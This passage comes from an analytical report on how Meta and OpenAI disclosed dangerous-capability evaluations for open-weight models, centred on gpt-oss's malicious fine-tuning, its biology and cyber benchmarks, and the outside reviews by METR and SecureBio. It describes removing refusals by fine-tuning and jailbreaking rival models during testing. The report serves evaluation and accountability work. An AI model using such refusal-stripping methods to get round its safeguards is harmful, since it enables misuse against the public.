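The researchers also combined the results of all five laboratory tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helps at least a little. This suggests that mid-2025 models probably gave novices a modest benefit, may have given them none, and are unlikely to have multiplied their success rate by much more than 2.5.

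The AI group also did better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). The researchers also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed the step in 21 of the 22 comparisons. They chose the combined model only after the trial, so it deserves less weight than an analysis planned in advance, but they label it clearly and anyone can look at the separate results.

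"No significant uplift" would have been an accurate summary of the trial's main outcome, but it would have omitted the best estimate, a 1.4-fold benefit, and the evidence against a very large benefit. Both findings are useful to readers who worry about AI and biology and to those who think the danger is exaggerated.

The paper also discloses two changes the researchers made. They lowered the standard for success in virus production after the trial, but before they learned who had used AI, and they replaced their planned statistical test. Both changes have reasonable explanations, and readers can evaluate them because the analysis plan and code are public.

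The study was published only after a board that included specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security had assessed the risks and authorised publication. The Frontier Model Forum, which helped pay for the study, had a representative on the board. The researchers thank Meta, among other companies, for help with designing and running the study.

The comparison is a little unfair to Meta, because Hong and colleagues ran their eight-week trial for publication, while Meta's study was a small part of a long paper about a new model. But Meta had already run the study, which was the expensive part, and could have reported the missing numbers in a few lines.

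### What Meta published afterwards

Meta does not appear to have released the data from the chemical and biological study since then. It also does not appear to have named the specialists who helped design the study, graded the plans or checked the results.

Outside researchers have been more worried about the same model. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* describes tests of three models from 2024, including Llama 3.1 405B, and reports that all three gave accurate instructions. It argues that some safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to put into words, as a barrier, and may therefore create a false sense of security.

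These dialogues don't refute Meta's study, because they had no control group and so can't show whether the model helped more than a search engine would have. Both findings could be correct if the instructions were easy to find online, or if they gave a modest advantage that Meta's study was too small to detect. If Meta had published its numbers, readers might have been able to tell which explanation was more likely.

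Meta published even less about Llama 4, which it released in April 2025. The model card, *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E*, covers chemical and biological weapons in two sentences. Meta writes that it applied "expert-designed and other targeted evaluations" to see whether the model could help people plan or carry out attacks, and that it did further red-teaming. The card gives no scores or conclusion and doesn't specify whether the tests included an uplift study.

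Meta does state a conclusion on cyber attacks, which is that Llama 4 models "do not introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes". It tested Llama 4 and rival models on automating attacks, exploiting security flaws and automating harmful workflows, but the model card gives no figures to support the conclusion.

Meta's framework requires a review of residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, before its leaders approve a release. Readers can therefore infer from Llama 3's release that Meta considered the model's chemical and biological risk acceptable, but they can't infer what the tests found.

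The *Meta Transparency Report*, an assessment of Llama 4 by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gave Meta a point for publishing its risk thresholds. Meta scored no points on disclosing the results of its risk tests, or on providing the code and prompts to reproduce them. The public therefore knows roughly what Meta's thresholds are, but has no test results to compare with them.

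Meta also scored zero for naming outside organisations that had tested the model before release. Stanford CRFM would have awarded that point to a company that disclosed it had used no outside testers, so the zero means only that Meta didn't tell the public whether anyone else had tested Llama 4.

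## Which gpt-oss results were published, and which were kept back?

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. It published much more evidence than Meta had for Llama 3. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes each dangerous capability test and charts the scores. A companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, explains how OpenAI tried to train the larger model to be as harmful as possible and then tested it again. Readers can see what kinds of tests OpenAI ran, who the human experts were and how the model compared with its rivals, but not most of the questions, the marking rubrics or the harmful versions of the model.

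OpenAI concluded that even a skilled and well-funded attacker couldn't bring gpt-oss-120b up to "High" capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. "High" is a threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. In biology, it means a model could give novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also concluded that the release wouldn't significantly advance what open models could already do in dangerous biology.

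### Malicious fine-tuning

In the paper, OpenAI describes malicious fine-tuning (MFT) by a hypothetical attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars. This attacker can't build a comparable model from scratch but can give an existing one a lot of extra training. For comparison, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about $4 million at an assumed $2 an hour.

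OpenAI simulated an attacker, using its own best training methods. It made one version of the model that almost never refused a request, and trained others to excel at either biology or cybersecurity. It trained the biology version on specialist questions, with access to a web browser, and the cybersecurity version on hacking puzzles. It didn't train a version for AI self-improvement, the third risk in its framework, because it thought extra training was unlikely to make much difference there.

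The training helped more in biology than in cybersecurity. OpenAI attributes most of the biology gain to web browsing and to the model no longer refusing requests. Neither helped much in cybersecurity, where the original model had never refused the test tasks and browsing rarely turned up anything useful.

OpenAI then compared the results with those of o3, its own hosted model, which it had already judged to be below High. For biology, it used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by bypassing them. It also compared the results with those of three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

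### The biology tests, one by one

#### Long-form biorisk questions

These questions require written answers about five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. OpenAI wrote the questions and detailed rubrics with Gryphon Scientific, a firm that had worked with dangerous pathogens in national security settings.

The released model scored about zero because it refused to answer. After malicious fine-tuning, it scored above the human expert baseline, which was roughly 20% according to the paper. The three open rivals did as well, within the margin of error. Because the model beat the experts on this test, which deals more directly with weapons than the other biology tests, OpenAI's conclusion that the model is below High has to depend on the other tests.

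The grading is hard to check. OpenAI used its o1-preview model as an autograder and reports "validating agreement with a trusted biosecurity expert", but gives no figure for the agreement. Readers could mostly rely on the scores if the expert and the autograder agreed on 95% of answers, but at 70% they would want to know which answers the two disagreed on. OpenAI also adjusted the rubric and the autograder after hearing from the expert, and doesn't say whether it then checked the agreement on new answers. This matters because a grader can easily be made to agree with an expert on the examples used to correct it.

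Readers can see the list of stages, the approximate expert score and the models' scores. The descriptions of the test don't include an example question or the number of questions.

#### Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting

This is a multiple-choice test, also made with Gryphon Scientific. Some answers are known only to people in the field, and others only to people who have tried the experiment. OpenAI gives two expert baselines. The 80th-percentile score, which a strong individual expert would reach, is 63%. The consensus score, calculated by marking the experts' most common answer to each question, is 80%. A group's consensus usually scores higher than its members do because their individual mistakes cancel out.

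All the models scored above 63%, the baseline for a strong expert, and none scored above 80%, the baseline for a panel of experts. Both comparisons are reasonable, but a single PhD scientist seems closer to the help a novice might otherwise look for. The paper's description of the test mentions only the 80% baseline, so someone who read it without the card could easily come away more reassured.

Outsiders cannot inspect the questions. OpenAI says it has never published them, which at least means no model could have memorised them from the internet.

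#### ProtocolQA

ProtocolQA tests whether a model can find and fix a serious mistake in a common laboratory protocol. As in its o3 report, OpenAI used a harder short-answer version, with 108 questions adapted from a public dataset by the research organisation FutureHouse. OpenAI compared the models with 19 scientists who had PhDs and at least a year of laboratory experience. Every model scored below the median expert's 42%, and below a higher baseline of 54%.

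This is the easiest of OpenAI's own biology tests to inspect because the original questions are public, but readers don't have OpenAI's short-answer versions or the instructions it gave to GPT-4o, the model that marked the answers. Public questions make cheating easier. When a model could browse the web, OpenAI blocked sites likely to contain the answers, used a classifier to look for cheating, and had people review everything the classifier flagged.

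With 108 questions, a score near 40% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so a model that scores a few points below the median expert might be just as good. The evidence that the model is worse would be stronger if it also scored below experts on a separate test of the same skill, and OpenAI built such a test.

#### TroubleshootingBench

OpenAI added TroubleshootingBench after outside reviewers, including the evaluation organisation METR (2025), commented on its methods. Scientists wrote down protocols they had used in the laboratory and that nobody could find online. For each protocol, they wrote three questions, each describing a mistake and the failed experiment that followed. They submitted more than 100 protocols, and OpenAI kept 52 after other experts checked them.

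Twelve experts who hadn't written the questions then answered one question per protocol, and the models answered the same 52 questions. OpenAI used the experts' 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as an "indicative threshold". All the models scored below it, and o3 scored highest among them.

The design is good, and OpenAI describes it clearly enough for readers to see how small the test is. A score of 36.4% is about 19 of 52 questions. A hypothetical model that scored 30% would have an approximate 95% confidence interval of 18% to 42%, which extends well past the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain, because the 80th percentile of twelve people lies between the third- and fourth-best scores, and one or two different recruits could have moved it by several points. The result is still evidence against expert-level troubleshooting, but 52 questions and twelve people are too few to support a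 claim as precise as "below the threshold".

Neither the questions nor the individual experts' scores are public. Publishing the scores would do no harm and would show how much the threshold depends on one or two experts.

#### SecureBio's tests

SecureBio ran four automated tests with OpenAI:

- The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers essential knowledge for working with a set of pathogens chosen by experts.
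- The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test has 200 questions on basic laboratory methods.
- The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI used the 101 questions that don't need images, because gpt-oss can only read text.
- World-Class Biology has 70 open-ended questions, marked against a rubric, on knowledge that few experts have.

According to the paper, the fine-tuned model averaged about the same as o3 across the four, and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. SecureBio didn't test Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 Thinking because they came out after it had finished.

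The model card includes an older virology test with 350 questions, on which every model beat the average human score of 40%. The paper gives an average expert score of 22% on the newer test, but that score is for the original version with images, so it isn't directly comparable with scores on the 101 text questions.

SecureBio also did manual red-teaming, gave the model long biological design tasks and tested it as an agent that solves problems in several steps. OpenAI summarises all this work in one sentence: the fine-tuned model generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528 but remained below o3 "in overall reliability and depth". The model and o3 were about level on the four automated tests, so the claim that it was worse than o3 presumably comes from the other work. Readers don't have the number of red-teamers, the time they spent or any examples of where the model fell short.

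Evaluators can publish more than this. SecureBio's 2026 *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covered a newer OpenAI model, using three of the same four tests. SecureBio says its full technical report, with every benchmark score and a complete description of its methods, is available on its website.

### The cyber tests

One of the two kinds of cyber test OpenAI used was the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text, called the flag. The model either finds the flag or doesn't, so marking needs no rubric or expert. OpenAI drew the challenges from public competitions, and an outsider could put together a similar set.

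On the professional-level challenges, the fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3. It scored slightly higher than the original gpt-oss, but the difference was within the margin of error. For each challenge, OpenAI measured whether the model would succeed at least once in 12 attempts. OpenAI estimates that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching a private copy of some software for flaws, but would probably attract attention by making them on somebody else's live system.

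The other test used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model must plan and carry out a whole attack. OpenAI describes five scenarios in about a paragraph each but hasn't published the environments. It had no human baseline for either kind of test, though it expected that a security professional could solve all the ranges and most of the challenges. No model solved any range without help.

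### What stayed private

| Withheld item | What readers have instead | Reason OpenAI gives |
|---|---|---|
| Most biology questions and all the rubrics | Topics and formats, often with the number of questions | None directly, though it stresses that unpublished questions can't have leaked into training data |
| Internal training data | A short description of each dataset | A fuller account of the method could help attackers |
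| Fine-tuned weights | The scores of the fine-tuned models | The same concern about attackers |
| Agreement between the autograder and the biosecurity expert | A statement that OpenAI checked it | None |
| Details of SecureBio's manual red-teaming | A one-sentence summary of its whole assessment | None |

There are strong reasons to withhold the weights and training data. Releasing the weights would give people a ready-made version of the model that the safety work was meant to guard against. OpenAI named four public datasets and several internal ones that it used for training, but didn't disclose how much of each went into the biology model. Readers can therefore see that it made a serious effort without learning how to reproduce the model.

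OpenAI could have published the agreement figure safely, since a percentage can't help anyone grow a pathogen. It could probably also have described the red-teaming more fully, for example by giving the number of people and hours, without revealing what the red-teamers asked.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have released the Gryphon Scientific questions or TroubleshootingBench since. In December 2025 it was still using its tacit knowledge test, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench to assess GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model. Publishing the questions would spoil the tests for later models, which is a practical reason to keep them private. OpenAI could still show them to a trusted outsider, or publish a few and retire those.

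### Where OpenAI's documents disagree

Readers can check the card against the paper because both cover the same model and many of the same tests, but the two don't always match.

The first mismatch is in ProtocolQA, where OpenAI calls 54% the experts' "consensus" score in the card but the 80th-percentile score in the paper. These are different measures, and on the tacit knowledge test they were 17 points apart. They could be equal on ProtocolQA, but more likely one of the labels is wrong. This doesn't change the result for gpt-oss, because every model was also below the median of 42%. It would matter for a later model that scored, say, 56%, since readers wouldn't know whether it had beaten a strong expert or the experts' consensus.

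The second mismatch is more important. The card states that no model could solve any cyber range "unaided or with hints". According to the paper, all models scored 0% "unless they were given hints", which implies that at least one model succeeded when given a rough plan of the attack. A model that can do this could speed up the work of an attacker who already knows what to do, whereas one that fails even with a plan lacks the skill to carry out the steps. OpenAI's main measure was success without hints, so its formal result stands either way, but readers can't tell how close the models came to it.

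The web version of OpenAI's model card still had the same wording on both points in June 2026.

OpenAI ran the paper's tests on a version of gpt-oss-120b saved shortly before training ended, while the card covers the release version. According to a footnote in the paper, the two versions have similar abilities, but their numbers aren't exactly comparable. This difference in versions may be why the fine-tuned model beats o3 by one point on tacit knowledge in the paper, while o3 comes first in the card. It can't explain why the same human score has two names. It might explain the cyber range results if gpt-oss was the model that succeeded with hints, but not if o3 was.

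### What the "below High" conclusion depends on

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and decided that the fine-tuned model was below the High capability threshold. The published evidence for this in biology is mixed. The model beat the experts on the long-form questions and beat a strong individual expert on the test of tacit knowledge, but it fell short on both tests of fixing faulty protocols. OpenAI points out that a text-only model is less useful in a laboratory, where people often need help with something they can see.

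The decision therefore depends heavily on how much weight the protocol tests deserve. The High threshold is about extra help for novices, but no test measured that directly. OpenAI didn't run an uplift study with novices. It compared the model with experts and with o3, and inferred from the results how much the model would help novices. This approach is reasonable if novices need expert troubleshooting to succeed, but less reassuring if they mostly lack good written instructions.

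The comparison with o3 also requires readers to trust OpenAI's earlier judgement that o3 is below High. If that judgement is right and gpt-oss is weaker than o3, then gpt-oss is below High too. OpenAI had treated another of its products, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology less than three weeks before it released gpt-oss. The threshold was therefore somewhere between o3 and ChatGPT agent, but neither gpt-oss document says exactly where.

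Every withheld item in the table above bears on this conclusion:

- The rubrics and the agreement figure would show whether the marking was too strict. That could put a model below an expert baseline when it should be above it.
- The training data and the fine-tuned weights would show whether OpenAI had really reached the model's limits.
- SecureBio's red-teaming notes would show what "reliability and depth" meant and how far the model was behind o3.
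- The protocol questions would show whether failing them is good evidence that a novice would fail too.

OpenAI reported several failed attempts to improve the model's performance, which is useful evidence of effort. Having the model answer a question several times and choosing the most common answer didn't help in biology. Other methods in cybersecurity, such as training on another model's successful solutions, raised scores by no more than four percentage points.

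Still, the paper lists reasons why the tests might understate the worst case. The training sets were fairly small and had gaps; for example, they contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. The tools were basic. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the model's original training data, and an attacker might make the model more capable by putting it back. To look for the effect of using less biology data, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with its o4-mini model and found no clear loss of ability. This suggests that putting the data back wouldn't easily make the model more capable, but OpenAI didn't test this.

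Most of the tests were also benign proxies, harmless tasks that need some of the same skills as an attack. OpenAI treats skill at troubleshooting an ordinary protocol as evidence of skill at troubleshooting a dangerous one. That is probably right for general laboratory skill, but the tests leave out problems specific to dangerous agents.

### What the "little advance" conclusion depends on

The comparison with other open models is easier to check, because outsiders can download all of the models and repeat the public tests. Grading errors also matter less to this comparison. If an autograder is too strict with every model equally, the scores are too low but the ranking is still right. OpenAI used its own models as graders, and if they scored OpenAI models too generously, gpt-oss would have looked better against its rivals, and its release riskier, than it really was.

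The main flaw in the comparison also makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it is. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be harmful but didn't do the same to the rival models, which also had no web browsing in most of its own biology tests. OpenAI acknowledges that this underestimates what an attacker could do with the rivals. The rivals also refused many of the long-form questions, and OpenAI says in the web version of the card that it used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals. The original PDF doesn't mention the jailbreaks.

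The one clear exception is TroubleshootingBench, where both the original gpt-oss and the fine-tuned version did significantly better than the open rivals. Its questions, like those in the tacit knowledge test, weren't available online, so no model could have memorised them. The 52 unpublished questions are the most important withheld item here, because an outsider who wanted to challenge OpenAI's conclusion would start with them. The fine-tuned weights matter less, since anyone can compare the released models as they are.

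OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally outperformed the DeepSeek model. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during testing, and OpenAI says they were capable enough that gpt-oss no longer advanced the frontier significantly. SecureBio hadn't tested either of them, so this claim depends on OpenAI's internal comparisons.

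In the original paper, OpenAI acknowledged that the release "may contribute a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities". It also warned that a series of open releases could reach High even if each added only a little. Comparing a release with existing models can't detect this cumulative increase, so OpenAI also needed the "below High" conclusion.

The original abstract of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* ended by saying that the results had contributed to the decision to release the model. The abstract of the 2026 conference version instead says they led the researchers to believe that the net new harm from the release "is limited". Harm also depends on things the tests didn't measure. OpenAI's own examples in the original paper were how easy a model is to run and fine-tune, and how often it makes things up.

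## What did the outside reviewers of gpt-oss see?

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its malicious fine-tuning: METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist who has co-written several papers on AI agents that exploit software flaws. They saw evidence that the public didn't, but the early results OpenAI gave them came from o4-mini, which OpenAI hosts itself. Only METR appears to have published its own account of the review.

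### What OpenAI shared

According to OpenAI's gpt-oss model card, the reviewers got an early draft of the malicious fine-tuning paper and unpublished details of the training data, the method and the scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). They also got benchmark results for a maliciously fine-tuned version of o4-mini, and they could question the researchers for one hour. METR says that it and the other reviewers also received transcripts of the fine-tuned o4-mini taking the tests, which the card doesn't mention.

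Transcripts are especially useful for judging elicitation. A score of 30% looks the same whether the model lacked the knowledge, refused to answer or ran out of time, and an attacker can fix refusals and time limits much more easily than missing knowledge. For gpt-oss, the public gets only a summary of this evidence. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that on the cyber tests the model often mismanaged its time, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon, but it doesn't give the frequency of each problem.

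| Evidence | Public | METR | SecureBio | Daniel Kang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early draft of the paper | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Details of the training data | Outline only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transcripts from the fine-tuned o4-mini | No | Yes | Yes, according to METR | Yes, according to METR |
| The fine-tuned gpt-oss, for testing | No | No sign of it | Yes | No sign of it |
| OpenAI's reasons for declining recommendations | For three of them | Yes, for its own | Not known | Not known |
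| Thresholds for High capability in biology | No | No | Not known | Not known |

o4-mini was a reasonable stand-in for gpt-oss when checking the method, because the two models had similar scores and a flaw in the training or the tests would probably have shown up with either. But the reviewers couldn't tell from o4-mini's results whether OpenAI had brought out gpt-oss's full capabilities.

### Reviewing the method and testing the model

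METR reviewed OpenAI's methodology, checking how OpenAI designed and ran its tests without repeating them. METR doesn't list gpt-oss, or any fine-tuned version of it, among the things it had access to. It checked the gpt-oss results afterwards by reading the published paper. OpenAI had also told METR which recommendations it had adopted and why it had declined the rest.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains this arrangement. OpenAI thought few outsiders had the infrastructure and skill for fine-tuning on this scale, so it would be more productive for them to review its work than to repeat it. That is a good reason not to ask METR to do the training, but it doesn't explain why METR couldn't run its own tests on the version OpenAI had already trained.

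SecureBio reviewed the method and also ran its own tests and red-teaming on that version. It is therefore the only one of the three known to have first-hand evidence about the model that OpenAI's conclusions concern. However, OpenAI doesn't say how long SecureBio had access. It also leaves some doubt about who did what, since it writes in the paper that it ran the automated tests "together" with SecureBio.

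SecureBio's evidence was weaker on how gpt-oss compared with other open models. Its comparison left out the two newest competing models. It also relied on software that gave DeepSeek R1-0528 web access, which OpenAI acknowledges introduced some uncertainty. Partly for this reason, OpenAI made further comparisons itself.

SecureBio doesn't appear to have published a report on gpt-oss. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, review the organisation's work in 2025 and mention pre-release assessments for leading developers, but don't name gpt-oss. They confirm that three of the four automated tests in the gpt-oss paper are private. Outsiders can download and fine-tune gpt-oss, but can't repeat those three tests without SecureBio's help.

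SecureBio has since published much more about its work for OpenAI. In its report on GPT-5.5, a hosted model, SecureBio says it tested two pre-release versions between 2 and 9 April 2026 with the biological content filter off. Under its current principles, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's where disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. Developers can have confidential business information removed, but not unfavourable results. SecureBio published these principles after the gpt-oss assessment, so it would be unfair to judge that assessment by them, but a similar statement would have answered most of the questions above.

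Kang doesn't appear to have published anything about the review either. OpenAI thanks him in the paper but doesn't say which recommendations were his, so readers can't tell what he thought of the method, or even whether he focused on cybersecurity.

### The limits on METR's review

OpenAI would consider a recommendation only if it concerned elicitation or additional tests, was relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be done within 14 business days with data OpenAI could obtain. METR describes this scope as intentionally narrow. A deadline is understandable before a release, but this one favoured fixing existing tests over gathering new kinds of evidence. For example, it left no time for an uplift study like Hong and colleagues' eight-week trial.

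METR didn't assess the model's overall capabilities or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. It also didn't consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss and then publishes the new weights. Someone without the money or skill to train that model could then misuse it. This is a realistic concern because companies download open-weight models to retrain them, but it fell outside OpenAI's threat model.

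METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its post to OpenAI for approval. Because OpenAI considers pre-release drafts confidential, it asked METR to remove one reference to differences between the published paper and the earlier draft. METR disclosed the edit and said its conclusions didn't change.

The edit is small, but it matters because METR had made the comparison while discussing OpenAI's criteria for High capability. Readers can infer that the two versions differed in a way METR thought relevant to those criteria, but they can't tell whether OpenAI had added, removed or only reworded something. METR did mark the omission, and OpenAI's stated reason for it was confidentiality, not danger to the public.

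OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. One requires assessors to get written approval before publishing anything, and treats the outputs of unreleased model versions as confidential. If SecureBio signed terms like these, the release of gpt-oss wouldn't have freed it to publish its results, because OpenAI never released the fine-tuned version that SecureBio tested. In another excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative and doesn't say which terms applied to the gpt-oss reviewers.

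OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors. It says that payment never depends on the results and that some decline it, but it doesn't say whether METR, SecureBio or Kang accepted.

### How many recommendations did OpenAI adopt?

OpenAI reports that the three reviewers made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers marked as highly urgent. METR reports making 17 recommendations, 6 of them urgent. The table below shows how many OpenAI implemented, by METR's count.

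| Type of recommendation | Urgent | Less urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 1 of 5 |
| Mitigations | None made | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 3 of 11 |

These figures add up to 8 of 17, but METR also writes that, according to the model card, OpenAI incorporated 9. The difference is probably METR's urgent request for clear criteria for High capability, which OpenAI lists as implemented but METR counts as only partly addressed.

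The card gives no separate total for METR, and its 9 refers to urgent recommendations from all three reviewers. METR may have mistaken that number for its own total. But OpenAI had told METR which of METR's recommendations it had adopted, so METR could have arrived at 9 independently.

The two sets of figures still seem inconsistent. Subtracting METR's numbers from OpenAI's leaves SecureBio and Kang with 5 recommendations, 6 of them urgent, which is impossible. OpenAI's numbers also imply that it adopted only 2 of the less urgent recommendations in total, while METR counts 3 adopted from its own list alone.

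All the figures would fit if SecureBio or Kang had also made one of the adopted recommendations that METR ranked lower, but marked it as urgent, and OpenAI had counted it once. SecureBio and Kang would then have made 5 further recommendations between them, all urgent. OpenAI would have adopted 9 of METR's 17 and 2 of those 5, or 11 in total. This is only a guess, but it requires just one overlap and no mistakes by either organisation.

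#### What the adopted recommendations changed

Some of METR's recommendations improved the evidence. METR had asked for extra checks on ProtocolQA, which tests whether models can fix mistakes in laboratory protocols. An earlier version of the test had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI fixed it and tested all the models again. METR also asked OpenAI to train on data that more closely resembled the test. OpenAI used o3 to insert mistakes into protocols from the internet, then trained gpt-oss to find them.

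Even after this targeted training, the model scored below the experts on ProtocolQA. That makes the low score harder to attribute to a lack of effort, and it is the best example of the review strengthening OpenAI's case.

METR was fairly generous in what it counted as implemented. For example, it asked for refusal rates before and after fine-tuning, and a breakdown of which failures came from refusals and which from lack of ability. It accepted instead several graphs of a version of the model trained only to stop refusing, and details of how OpenAI trained it.

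#### What readers can't see

If OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 recommendations, it did not adopt the other 11. The model card describes only the three urgent ones among those 11. METR's post describes its six urgent recommendations, but OpenAI at least partly addressed all of them, so neither document describes the remaining eight that OpenAI did not adopt.

By METR's count, OpenAI didn't implement eight of METR's less urgent recommendations, and these may well be the same eight. Four of them were for additional tests, but readers don't know what those tests would have measured. OpenAI later wrote that it had provided rationales for the recommendations it didn't adopt. METR confirms that it received them, but the public has reasons for only three. OpenAI could probably list the other eight in a few lines, leaving out any hazardous details.

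### Three urgent recommendations that OpenAI declined

OpenAI doesn't say who made the three urgent recommendations it declined. They probably came from SecureBio or Kang, since OpenAI at least partly addressed all of METR's urgent ones.

One recommendation was to use best-of-N scaffolding in every test, so that the model produces several attempts and keeps the best. OpenAI replied that it had already done some of this work and expected little gain from repeating everything. It had tried similar methods, such as taking the most common of several answers, and they had not raised scores, which gives its reply some support.

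But OpenAI reports no such experiment on the two protocol tests, which matter most to its conclusion that the model is below High. Those tests have written answers, so the most common one is hard to identify, and another model would probably have to pick the best. In the paper's list of limitations, OpenAI says best-of-N with a language model as judge is one method that might have raised its scores. It would have been worth trying on at least those two tests.

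OpenAI also declined to remove ProtocolQA from its thresholds. The reviewer had objected that the test covers the risk from real-world troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI accepted that ProtocolQA has limitations but replied that it gives a unique safety signal, that removing it would leave a major gap, and that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release. Keeping the test is easy to defend, since an imperfect test of an important skill is usually better than none. By then OpenAI had also added TroubleshootingBench as a second test of the same skill.

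The remaining recommendation was about combining open and hosted models. OpenAI describes it very briefly, but the idea seems to be that an attacker could use a hosted model for every question it will answer and gpt-oss for the rest, which could make the pair more useful than either model alone. OpenAI replied that its hosted models hadn't refused the harmless proxy tasks, so the comparison would reveal little about how well an open model could help with the parts of real malicious tasks that hosted models refuse.

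This is a fair reason to skip the comparison on the protocol tests. But OpenAI makes an exception for the long-form biorisk questions, which hosted models do refuse. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored above the experts on those questions. A comparison on that test might have shown how much gpt-oss adds for an attacker who already has access to a stronger hosted model.

### The thresholds that OpenAI didn't share

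METR's most important unresolved request was that OpenAI state clear criteria for rating a model as High, such as which expert baselines the model would have to exceed, and explain the reasoning behind them. OpenAI writes in the card that it "clarified the preparedness criteria" and kept ProtocolQA as a required part of the assessment. According to METR, the clarification was that the decision is "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more".

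METR raised the matter again after it saw the published paper. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High capability in biology and chemistry. It didn't tell METR what the thresholds were or how it had chosen and registered them, and METR reports no reason for withholding this.

#### Why the rule matters

METR was concerned about the criteria because o3, which OpenAI had rated below High, already scored above the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. Any doubt about o3's rating also affects gpt-oss, which OpenAI judged partly by comparison with o3.

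TroubleshootingBench raised the number of biology tests in the card to five. o3 and the fine-tuned gpt-oss both beat the human baseline on two of them, fell short on the two protocol tests, and scored between the two baselines for tacit knowledge (63% and 80%). The same scores could put both models on either side of the High threshold, as these invented rules show:

| Possible rule for rating a model High | Tests on which both models beat the baseline | Rating |
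|---|---|---|
| Beat the baseline on every test | 3 of 5 | Below High |
| Beat the baseline on most tests, with 63% for tacit knowledge | 3 of 5 | High |
| Beat the baseline on most tests, with 80% for tacit knowledge | 2 of 5 | Below High |
| Beat the baseline on the long-form questions | 1 of 1 | High |

A rule like the first makes sense if novices can't succeed without expert troubleshooting. But a developer could come up with this argument after seeing which tests its model had failed. Readers can't exclude that possibility without knowing what OpenAI decided beforehand.

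#### Pre-registered and holistic

OpenAI's two answers are compatible. Under its Preparedness Framework, staff making the decision consider both test results and other evidence, such as how reliable the tests were. An advantage over a fixed rule is that staff can allow for a badly written test that wrongly makes a model look dangerous or harmless.

It also means that the registered thresholds don't determine the rating on their own. OpenAI gives an indicative threshold for TroubleshootingBench and reports that the fine-tuned gpt-oss didn't meet its indicative thresholds on protocol tests, but it doesn't say whether the model met them on the other biology tests. If the model did, OpenAI must have decided that the protocol tests outweighed the rest, and its reasons would be more informative than any of the scores.

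Outsiders also can't check a pre-registration that only the developer has seen. Ideally, METR would like developers to publish fixed thresholds and not revise them for each new model. It recognises that this is difficult when developers add new tests, so as a compromise it suggests that they share updated thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests.

OpenAI added TroubleshootingBench in response to the review and used the 80th percentile of the experts' scores as its threshold. It is unclear whether OpenAI chose this threshold before it tested any model or after it had seen the results. Giving the threshold to METR in advance would have settled the question without making the threshold public.

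METR's task was to check that the justification was clear and that OpenAI had elicited the supporting evidence properly. OpenAI didn't ask it to judge whether the thresholds were right, so even if OpenAI had shared them, that wouldn't have meant METR endorsed them.

### Did the reviewers agree with OpenAI's conclusion?

None of the three reviewers appears to have said publicly whether they agree that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was below High. They may have been satisfied with the tests after OpenAI adopted their recommendations, but a reviewer can think a test was well run and still doubt that it rules out the model giving novices serious help.

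OpenAI later wrote that it had been more productive to focus the outside assessors on "confirmation of the claims". In its post, METR confirms the narrower point that OpenAI implemented five of METR's six urgent recommendations and partly addressed the sixth.

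## What evidence came with Meta's open releases of 2026?

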